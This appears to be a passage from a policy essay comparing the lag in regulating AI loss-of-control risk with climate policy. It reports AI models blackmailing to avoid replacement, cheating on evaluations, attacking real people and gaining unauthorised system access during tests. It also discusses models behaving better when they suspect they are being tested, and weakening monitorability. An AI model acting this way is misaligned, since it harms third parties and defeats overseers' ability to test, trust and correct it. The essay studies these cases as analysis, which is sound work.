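Researchers have demonstrated the premise about training, though mostly in small systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and no one could have told the two apart from its score during training.

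The conclusion is an extrapolation from these premises. It requires a system that can defeat the people and software supervising it, and nobody has observed one do that with catastrophic results. Bostrom added that a weak system with bad goals would have reason to behave well while people were watching and could still correct it, which he called the treacherous turn. This follows from the rest of the argument, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a safe system and a dangerous one waiting for an opportunity would both behave well in a laboratory. Greenhouse theory did not have this problem, because flat readings from Keeling would have cast serious doubt on the forecast of warming from fossil fuels.

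### What tests have found since 2025

Researchers can now observe harmful AI behaviour in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies access to email at a fictional firm, and in some versions let them discover that someone planned to replace them. Models from every developer sometimes took harmful steps, including blackmail, to avoid replacement or to complete their assigned goal. The researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve either aim, so the results show that this behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how common it would be in an ordinary office.

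Other misbehaviour appeared in tests that weren't designed to provoke it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found models cheating on tests of their abilities. In one case, a faulty set-up had made a cybersecurity task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says this caused no damage. It treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detector may have missed some.

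A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, during another AISI cybersecurity test. The institute had given AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes it as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. This weakens the most reassuring explanation, that the model thought the scenario wasn't real.

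Anthropic found four cases in its own records in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The comfortable explanation is more plausible here, because the instructions described a simulation without internet access and a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A second search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

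Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its first three cases and the AISI incident to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second alignment problem is close to what Omohundro predicted, since a system with an innocuous assignment treated other people's interests as irrelevant to it. But the assignment came from the testers, and none of these cases required a hidden goal that the model carried from one task to another. The cases support the claim that useful subgoals can be harmful, but are much weaker evidence that training produces systems with lasting aims of their own, which the catastrophic versions of the argument depend on.

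This is still a considerable change from 2014, when Bostrom had no such systems to examine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* found such scenarios only weakly plausible. That judgement now looks a little cautious about the early links in the argument, but it holds up well for the final link.

### Why these results are weaker than a physical record

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs the same amount of infrared radiation whether or not a scientist is measuring it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways this can mislead testers. A model can underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or it can appear more cooperative than it is. A forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, compares the problem to the observer effect in physics,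 where measuring a thing disturbs it. The comparison is fair but understates the difficulty of testing AI, because physicists can usually calculate the disturbance and subtract it.

Whether a model thinks it is being tested can greatly affect its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model had written in its reasoning. It resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in under 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This is only a correlation, since something else about a run could have affected both the conclusion and the behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a more direct test by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Its researchers saw more covert harmful behaviour when they removed a model's awareness of the test and less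 when they added awareness. A reassuring result may therefore understate how badly a model behaves in use, and testers have no reliable way to correct for this.

Models' awareness of being tested is also rising. Hobbhahn put it at 1 to 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and at 20.6 percent in experimental models later that year. By late 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend line. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but at 96 percent, researchers have hardly any runs without that suspicion to compare with the rest.

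Climate change became easier to measure over time, because each year of emissions made the warming larger relative to natural variation and each year of readings made the record longer. AI risk may become harder to measure. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of the main safeguards is to have another model read the text in which an agent plans its actions, which works only while that text reflects what the agent will do.

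Much of the evidence also belongs to the companies being examined. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Faster research bears on loss of control because it leaves less time to find faults. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But outsiders cannot check those conclusions as they could check Keeling's readings, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Such studies do not always require this much secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment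 risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found little need to redact anything important to its conclusions, beyond what the text notes.

The results do not provide a numerical estimate of the risk either. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act in ways that contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, as noted in a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument for the new rating is a chain of probabilities expressed in words. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", partly because the training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it. The report also lists as a limitation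 that models may be aware they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. Later scientists could find that the range in degrees given by Charney's panel was wrong, but it is hard to know what, short of a disaster, would show that "low" was wrong.

METR's October 2026 review of that report is the best available summary of how good the evidence is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They describe their review as relatively lightweight,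 and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Reassurance based on the limited capabilities of AI systems stops being valid as those capabilities grow. A lawmaker who asks whether these systems are dangerous will therefore hear "probably not yet" from people who doubt that their methods would detect when that answer changes.

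### Would better evidence have brought rules sooner?

Climate policy was slow even with measurements. The Kyoto limits took effect 144 years after Tyndall published his main results, 109 years after Arrhenius's forecast and 47 years after Keeling's first readings. Counting from Tyndall is unfair because he was not warning anyone, but even 47 years is a long delay.

The early climate warnings were also predictions of something nobody had detected. When Johnson's advisers reported, average temperatures had not clearly risen since about 1940, and Charney's panel explained why the warming might go undetected for decades. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect to take another decade or more. Governments still agreed the climate convention two years later, much as they had agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals largely on the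 basis of theory. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were likewise warning of something not yet detected but, unlike them, climate scientists in the 1960s and 1970s could point to a measured cause.

Detecting human influence on the climate may have helped policy somewhat. The IPCC first found a "discernible human influence" in 1995, two years before governments agreed the Kyoto limits. But in July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that spared developing countries new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not dispute the science. Precision also seems to have mattered little. In 2013, eight years after Europe began trading carbon permits, the IPCC was still giving Charney's range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide.

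Because carbon dioxide causes warming in a known way, negotiators could regulate it by writing a limit in tonnes and checking whether a country had met it. Loss of control has no such unit. Laws use training compute to decide which models to cover, but the amount of compute does not show whether a model has the intended goals. The missing evidence seems most likely to slow AI policy here, and people who tried to shape the early rules describe this problem.

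In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company understood the general dangers of AI in 2023 and 2024 but not their exact form or the best way to test for them. He argued that rules written then might have imposed pointless work while missing the most important risks. He drew on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, where 95 percent of the compliance effort under a rigid list of requirements would very likely have gone to things that hardly mattered. A company can rewrite such a policy more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute. Amodei has an obvious interest in how the rules turn out, but his explanation fits Anthropic's record, since the company backed the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois and had mixed views on the stricter SB 1047.

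When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and several members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands themselves cause delay. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research for decades to put off regulation. To show the resemblance, the paper includes a difficult exercise in which readers guess which of three unattributed quotations came from the AI debate and which from opponents of action on smoking and climate.

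The resemblance does not show that the recent demands for evidence are insincere. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, the people who want evidence-based AI policy are a varied group, and the evidence on loss of control is thinner than the evidence on smoking was in 1965. Their better argument distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring registration, risk assessments or incident reports. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence. Of the 15 process rules and institutions that Casper and colleagues recommend, the United States and Britain each had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government institute to study AI, while the European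 Union had nine.

The American state laws have since added several more. Newsom signed California's disclosure law a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Lobbying and other objections to that bill make it hard to say how much the evidence mattered, but one would expect this pattern if weak evidence delayed limits on AI far more than it delayed disclosure rules.

Process rules can fix only some of the problems with the evidence. A law could require companies to give regulators the unredacted documents, as Casper and colleagues propose, which would remove much of the secrecy but would not address models' ability to recognise tests. Unless the science improves, an Illinois auditor examining a developer in 2028 will face the same difficulty METR faced in 2026, and may reach a similar verdict.

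Amodei now thinks the wait for evidence is over. In his essay, he says the risks are "clearly here" and calls for mandatory testing on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government power to block a model's release. His main evidence is about cybersecurity, where Claude Mythos Preview showed what a model could do. He says only that serious risks from loss of control "may not be far behind" the biological ones. The strongest case for binding rules in 2026 therefore rests on misuse, which researchers can measure, and loss of control is included partly because it is grouped with those risks.

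Once such a law existed, the effect of weak evidence would depend on who had to prove what. Amodei's essay is ambiguous on this point. It compares models to aircraft, which manufacturers must show to be safe, and proposes blocking any model that falls short of high safety standards. Its detailed proposal, however, lets the government act against a model it determines poses unacceptable risks. Jurkovic and colleagues judged catastrophe unlikely but could not confidently rule out misalignment. A finding like that could keep a model off the market under the aircraft standard, but the company could probably release the model under the detailed proposal.

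## Does a faster onset shorten the lag or only make it more costly?

The scientists who warned about carbon dioxide in 1979 described harm decades away, whereas many people who warn about AI expect severe harm within years. Onset is the time between a warning and the serious harm it describes. A short onset could make governments act sooner, since the people in office would face the consequences themselves. It also makes any given delay more harmful, because the danger grows more in the same amount of time.

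How much a hazard grows during a policy lag depends on the hazard's growth rate as well as the lag's length. If some measure of the hazard doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*d*). If lawmakers acted twice as fast on AI as on climate but the hazard also doubled twice as fast, it would grow by the same factor before they acted.

### How far the hazard moves during a delay

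Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose slowly. In the Mauna Loa series that Keeling began and the US agency NOAA now maintains, the annual average rose 5.8 percent in 13 years, from 336.8 parts per million in 1979 to 356.5 in 1992, when governments agreed the climate convention (NOAA, 2024). By 2005, when the Kyoto limits took effect, the concentration was 13 percent above its 1979 level.

These percentages slightly understate the effect of the delay, because they include the roughly 280 parts per million already in the air before industry. The amount people had added grew by roughly 35 percent between 1979 and 1992. Warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so on Charney's estimate of 3°C per doubling, the rise over those 13 years adds 3 × log₂(356.5/336.8), or about 0.25°C, once the oceans have warmed in response. That warming matters, but the negotiators in Rio still faced much the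 same problem that Charney's panel had described.

The usual measure of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's chance of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

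The table applies that doubling time to some delays that are already in law or under discussion.

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act's deadline for its most important rules | 180 days | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Guterres's deadline for a global framework | 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Illinois law, from signature to first audits | about 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
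| A two-year legislative delay | 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times |

If the trend held for two years, the time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. If it held for 26 years, the full length of the climate lag, time horizons would double 87 times, which nobody expects.

The factor of 100 depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January update (2026) put this at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 197 days for those released since 2019. At those rates, the time horizon would grow 48-fold or 13-fold in two years. Progress could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). That study used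 a different index, so we can't simply apply its factor of two to the 3.6-month doubling time. But even the slowest of these rates gives a 13-fold rise in two years, compared with a 13 percent rise in carbon dioxide over 26 years.

A pause by developers would offset some of the legislative delay. In November 2026, Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which is about 0.5 to 0.8 of a doubling. If progress stopped completely during each wait, it would take eight to twelve waits to offset a two-year legislative delay.

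### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon of 27 hours describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and standards that no program can score. METR therefore compares the person in its measure to a new hire or freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knows the project.

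Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. A January note from METR (2026), by one of the measure's main authors, reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. It also warns against reading too much into any one figure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20.

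The comparison of delays needs only the doubling time, which is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, allowed for errors in the human times, including errors from failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

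It is less clear how much improvement each doubling represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past that range, so the problem affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. On this view, dividing a factor of 100 by a rise of 6 percent cannot give a meaningful relative speed for the two dangers.

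The time horizon also measures ability, not danger. Loss of control, for example, also depends on what a model is trying to do and how well people supervise it, and neither has to get worse as models handle longer tasks. But the factor of 100 does show that a law that takes two years to make will apply to very different models from the ones its drafters had in mind.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks even that overstates the change. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than those models managed in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than at Google. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 is a delay of only 18 months, so models would match today's benchmark results in real work by the middle of 2028 if their performance there improved at the same rate. More importantly, Naam found that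 OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern lasts, a two-year delay will matter far less than the table suggests.

### Would a nearer danger bring rules sooner?

The distance of climate harm weakened the case for climate policy, partly because discounting gives less weight to harms and benefits the later they come. At a rate of 3 percent a year, harm 50 years away counts for 23 percent of its full value, while the same harm 3 years away counts for 92 percent. Politicians probably discount more steeply, because harm that arrives after they leave office loses them no votes. A US senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, and on the shorter forecasts severe harm from AI would arrive well before then. When harm is near, there is also much less of the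 conflict between generations that Ojanen found in climate policy.

The public is uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

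These polls fit the idea that people pay more attention to a near danger, but they cannot show that nearness causes the concern. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about a job, an electricity bill or a child's homework. People may also fear human extinction because it would be so terrible whenever it happened. A better test would describe the same danger to randomly assigned groups, vary only the date, and compare how much regulation each group would accept.

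A threat's nearness can only influence officials who believe it is near. Amodei recalls that in the first years of commercial AI, people who looked only at what the models could do saw something closer to a consumer app, and few policymakers could be persuaded that it needed more than a hands-off approach. Officials give less weight to harm the later they expect it, and they may expect it much later than the date in the warning. The Resources article concludes from the shorter timescale that efforts to reduce AI risk must begin immediately. The shorter timescale is a sound reason for governments to hurry, but we can't infer from it that they will.

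Short-term forecasts, such as those for 2027, are politically risky because they can soon be proved wrong. Climate scientists largely avoided this risk, since a forecast made in 1990 for 2050 could not be tested for decades. Naam is already using the gap between real work and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, to argue that influential forecasts are wrong. If several such dates pass without a disaster, legislators may treat the next warning as another false alarm, even if the forecasters were wrong by only a few years.

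Since 2023, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI developers, but Congress, which heard the same warnings, has not. A faster onset may therefore help shorten the lag, but it has not been enough to overcome the other obstacles at the federal level.

### Less time to learn, build and negotiate

Speed also makes good rules harder to write. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could change it cheaply but does not know which changes it needs. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

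Suppose convincing evidence of harm arrives at time *E* and the technology becomes hard to control at time *H*. A law that takes *L* years to make comes in time only if *L* < *H* − *E*. Fossil fuels were already hard to control when the evidence arrived, because whole economies were running on coal and oil by 1979. With AI, *H* may still come after *E*, but rapid progress makes *H* earlier. Nothing automatically shortens *L* to compensate, because elections, committee hearings and court challenges take as long as they did in 1990.

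Amodei thinks rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have missed the main risks, but in the same June 2026 essay he is just as worried about acting too late. Congress can take several years to act, and he writes that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. He welcomes policymakers' new openness but worries that their early actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. At METR's rate, a year is 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten.

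The essay doesn't explain how it arrived at a year, so the figure is best read as an informed impression. Some of the gap was also deliberate. By Amodei's account, Anthropic and other advocates had concentrated on measures, such as disclosure laws and chip export controls, that would keep options open and prepare for "a fast reaction in the future". That strategy makes sense only if legislatures can move quickly once the evidence arrives, and Amodei complains in the same essay that they cannot. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington in June 2026. It also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

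Even specialists have trouble learning at this pace. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. By November METR's figure had risen to 27 hours, close to the original guess. METR had changed the tasks in between, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, and it is unclear whether Cotra's original guess or later doubts were right. A legislative committee that took expert evidence in January and again in March would have heard two different accounts of the year ahead.

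The tests used to measure AI also become outdated. METR released an expanded set of tasks in January 2026, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not cover every important release. A new regulator would have to hire staff, design its own tests and defend them in court. By the time it could enforce anything, the strongest models might be too capable for those tests to measure. Keeling's instrument, by contrast, was still suited to its purpose decades after he installed it.

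A faster onset would hurt diplomacy most. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by only 5 percent in the decade between the Berlin conference and the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force. If negotiators worked on AI at the same pace, they could spend the first year defining a dangerous model, and by then many ordinary products could meet the definition.

Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by writing general duties into a statute and letting an agency update the details. The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary this kind of role. Delegation speeds up later revisions, but lawmakers still have to pass the first law, and opponents of regulation have good reason to fight hardest over a statute that leaves so much to be decided later.

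### What if the effects arrive slowly?

Everything so far has assumed that harm follows soon after capability. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the view of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were still "normal" technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models.

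They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They also see a growing gap between what AI achieves on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

METR's November update supports part of this. Its researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap is not fixed.

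The slow-diffusion view is more convincing about jobs and hospitals than about severe harms. A hospital has to buy a system, train its staff and satisfy a regulator. A criminal who wants to break into a company needs only access to a model, and the slowness that delays other organisations' use of AI also delays their security updates, which helps the attacker. Loss of control could begin inside a frontier developer, where staff adopt new models before anyone else. Some kinds of misuse still face physical obstacles, because a pathogen has to be made in a laboratory even when a design exists. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge these dangers. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want more investment in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence.

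They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object to people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. They are therefore closer to some advocates of regulation than you would expect from the labels. The two groups disagree mainly about how much time there is and what governments should do with it.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right about timing, AI resembles climate change more closely than most of the warnings imply. Voters would feel the effects gradually, politicians could leave much of the work to their successors, and a lag of ten or twenty years would be plausible. Climate policy would then be a better guide to the length of the delay, but the delay would do less damage than under a faster onset, because agencies could learn from early harms and correct their first rules.

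If the faster forecasts are right, a lag of several decades is hardly possible. Either governments adopt binding rules within a few years, or severe harm comes first and any government that survives it probably regulates soon afterwards. The lag would be shorter than climate policy's in both cases, but in the second the rules would come too late to prevent the harm.

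## Does it matter whether harm builds up or follows a threshold?

Warming from carbon dioxide is a cumulative harm, which grows roughly in step with the total amount emitted. A government that waits for visible damage before limiting emissions can therefore still prevent much of the harm. Loss of control of AI, as Bostrom describes it, is a threshold harm, which stays small until AI systems pass some point and is then very large or irreversible. Waiting could be a much worse mistake with AI if the first serious damage is itself a catastrophe.

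Whether harm builds up or follows a threshold could affect the policy lag in two ways. Visible damage puts pressure on politicians, and a threshold harm may cause very little of that damage before the threshold is crossed. The difference also changes how much a country gains by free-riding, which was one of the main causes of delay in climate policy.

### What another year of delay costs

The IPCC's best estimate, from 2021, is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, and the relationship is nearly linear. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so another year adds 0.45 × 40/1,000, or about 0.02°C. Five more years add about 0.09°C, which overstates the effect of delaying a law by five years, since no plausible law would end all emissions at once. The damage may grow faster than the temperature, but this arithmetic doesn't make any particular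 year the last chance to act, so a finance minister can always argue, accurately, that one more year will make little difference.

For threshold harm, suppose that AI will reach a catastrophic threshold within the next ten years, with an equal chance in each year, and that good rules would prevent the catastrophe if they came first. Each year without rules then adds ten percentage points to the chance of crossing the threshold unprotected. If the catastrophe would cause harm X, the expected harm from waiting *n* years is *n*X/10. This also grows linearly, so an early year of delay adds as much expected harm as a later one.

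| Years without rules | Warming added at 40 billion tonnes a year | Chance of having crossed the AI threshold | Chance of crossing it in the next year, if not yet crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02°C | 10% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.05°C | 30% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.09°C | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.16°C | 90% | 100% |

After five years of emissions, governments can measure a little more warming, but after five years in the AI example they have seen either a catastrophe or nothing. A government that has seen nothing faces twice the risk in the sixth year that it faced in the first. Real governments do not know that the limit is ten years. They may take a run of quiet years as evidence that the threshold is further away than forecasters thought, or that it does not exist. That inference is reasonable up to a point, but the quiet years would look the same if it were wrong.

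Governments can also correct mistakes more easily when harm builds up. Europe's carbon market began in 2005 with too many permits, and their price fell almost to zero in 2007. The error led to some extra emissions, and governments tightened the later phases. When harm follows a threshold, a catastrophe could be the first clear sign that a rule was too weak.

### How a known threshold could help a treaty

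A threshold might make policy easier in one respect. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) examines whether fear of a catastrophe could overcome free-riding between countries. In its model, *N* identical countries each choose how much to cut their emissions. Each unit a country cuts is worth *b* to every country. A country that cuts *q* units pays *cq*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If total cuts fall short of a threshold *T*, every country also loses *X*.

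Without the catastrophe, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by cutting little whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cut more. A country acting alone cuts *b*/*c* units, while the best outcome for the group requires each country to cut *N* times as much.

The threshold can change this. If every other country cuts its fair share, *T*/*N*, the last country can cause the catastrophe by holding back. It will prefer to do its share if

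X ≥ (*c*/2)(*T*/*N* − *b*/*c*)².

The right-hand side is the net amount the country would save by falling back to *b*/*c*. When the loss exceeds that saving, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs. A treaty then only has to settle each country's part. It needs no penalties, because the threat of catastrophe deters countries from leaving.

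Coordination is enough to prevent a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would be very bad. In Barrett's example with 20 countries, prevention is worthwhile for the group once the loss reaches 50, but coordination is enough only when the loss is at least 420.5. Between those values the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and no treaty in the example prevents the disaster. People who fear human extinction from AI would presumably put the loss well above any such level.

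The result also depends on everyone knowing where the threshold is. If countries are unsure only about the size of the loss, little changes, because they can weigh the expected loss. But the dilemma returns if the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range. A country that does slightly less than its share then makes catastrophe only slightly more likely, and it keeps the whole saving while sharing the added risk with everyone else.

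Barrett finds that it makes little difference whether the uncertainty has thin or fat tails. This limits the fat-tails argument in Resources, because a small chance of ruin may give the world a strong reason to reduce AI risk without giving any one country a reason to stop free-riding.

### What happened when people played the game

Laboratory experiments largely support the theory. In one by Milinski and colleagues, which Barrett describes, groups of six students started with €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Players kept their remaining money if their group raised €120. Otherwise, each had a 90 percent chance of losing it. If everyone paid €2 every round, each player would keep €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody paid, yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett thinks so many failed almost certainly because the players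 could not communicate.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) ran an experiment with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Students could announce non-binding pledges before deciding how many chips to contribute. The threshold was 150 chips for some groups, and for the others a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after everyone had decided.

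The theory predicts exactly how much uncertainty makes cooperation break down. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price less the €0.05 it would have earned. If the range is *w* chips wide, holding back that chip adds €15/*w* to the player's expected loss. Free-riding is therefore profitable once *w* is greater than 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
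|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The change came where the theory predicted. The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Beyond the dividing line, no group reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than seven percent. In an earlier experiment, in 2012, also with groups of ten, Barrett and Dannenberg had found that cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain but suffered little when the size of the loss was uncertain.

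The last column of the table gives reason for caution about voluntary declarations. When the range was wide, players told the researchers they had made pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Governments and companies that sign a document like the Paris Call may be more sincere, but they have similar incentives when nobody knows how much restraint is enough.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing only gradual harm. Warnings about a point of no return may therefore help somewhat even if nobody knows where it is.

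The participants in these experiments were students playing a single round for small sums, with identical costs. Governments negotiate for years, have unequal stakes and can punish each other through trade. The experiments show how abruptly the incentive to cooperate can disappear, but not how a particular negotiation would go.

### Where is the threshold for AI?

AI is well on the uncertain side of the dividing line. The students knew that a threshold existed, its unit and its possible range, while experts on AI disagree about all three. Training compute has a unit, but nobody has shown that catastrophe begins at any particular amount.

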